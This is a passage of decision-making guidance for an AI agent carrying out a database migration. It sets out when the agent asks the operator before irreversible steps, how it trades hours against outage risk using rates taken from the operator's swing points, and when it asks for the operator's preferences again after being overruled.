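| When to ask | Ask before switching to the new system and before any other step you can't undo. Ask if the estimated outage risk rises above 1.5%. |
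| | Otherwise, ask only if you expect the answer to be worth more than a 0.175-point cut in outage risk. |
| When to elicit preferences again | Do this if a plan falls outside the ranges, if an outage would affect new people, if the operator overrules two of your last ten choices, or after any outage. |

The rates come from the swing points. An hour is worth 0.2 percentage points of outage risk if time has 40 points, and 0.3 if it has 60. The agent can use these rates for decisions that nobody anticipated. Suppose skipping a check would save an hour. The agent should skip it if that adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, but run it if skipping adds 0.4. At 0.25, the operator's answers don't determine which is better, so the agent can choose whichever option is easier to reverse.

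The guidance gives rates instead of weights because weights mean little without their ranges. An operator can also judge "an hour for 0.2 percentage points" more easily than a decimal weight.

For questions during the migration, the value-of-information rule uses a threshold of 0.175 points, because this operator would give up that much to avoid one interruption. The threshold doesn't apply to approvals that the operator asked for in order to keep the final say.

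Two overruled choices out of ten is a reasonable trigger for asking again. If the rates were right and the operator followed them 95% of the time, two or more choices would be overruled by chance in about 9% of sets of ten. The agent should first ask why the operator overruled it. If a new fact explains both cases, such as customers now using the database overnight, only the affected rates need new answers. Otherwise, the operator should give new swing points without seeing the old ones, so that the earlier numbers don't influence the new answers.
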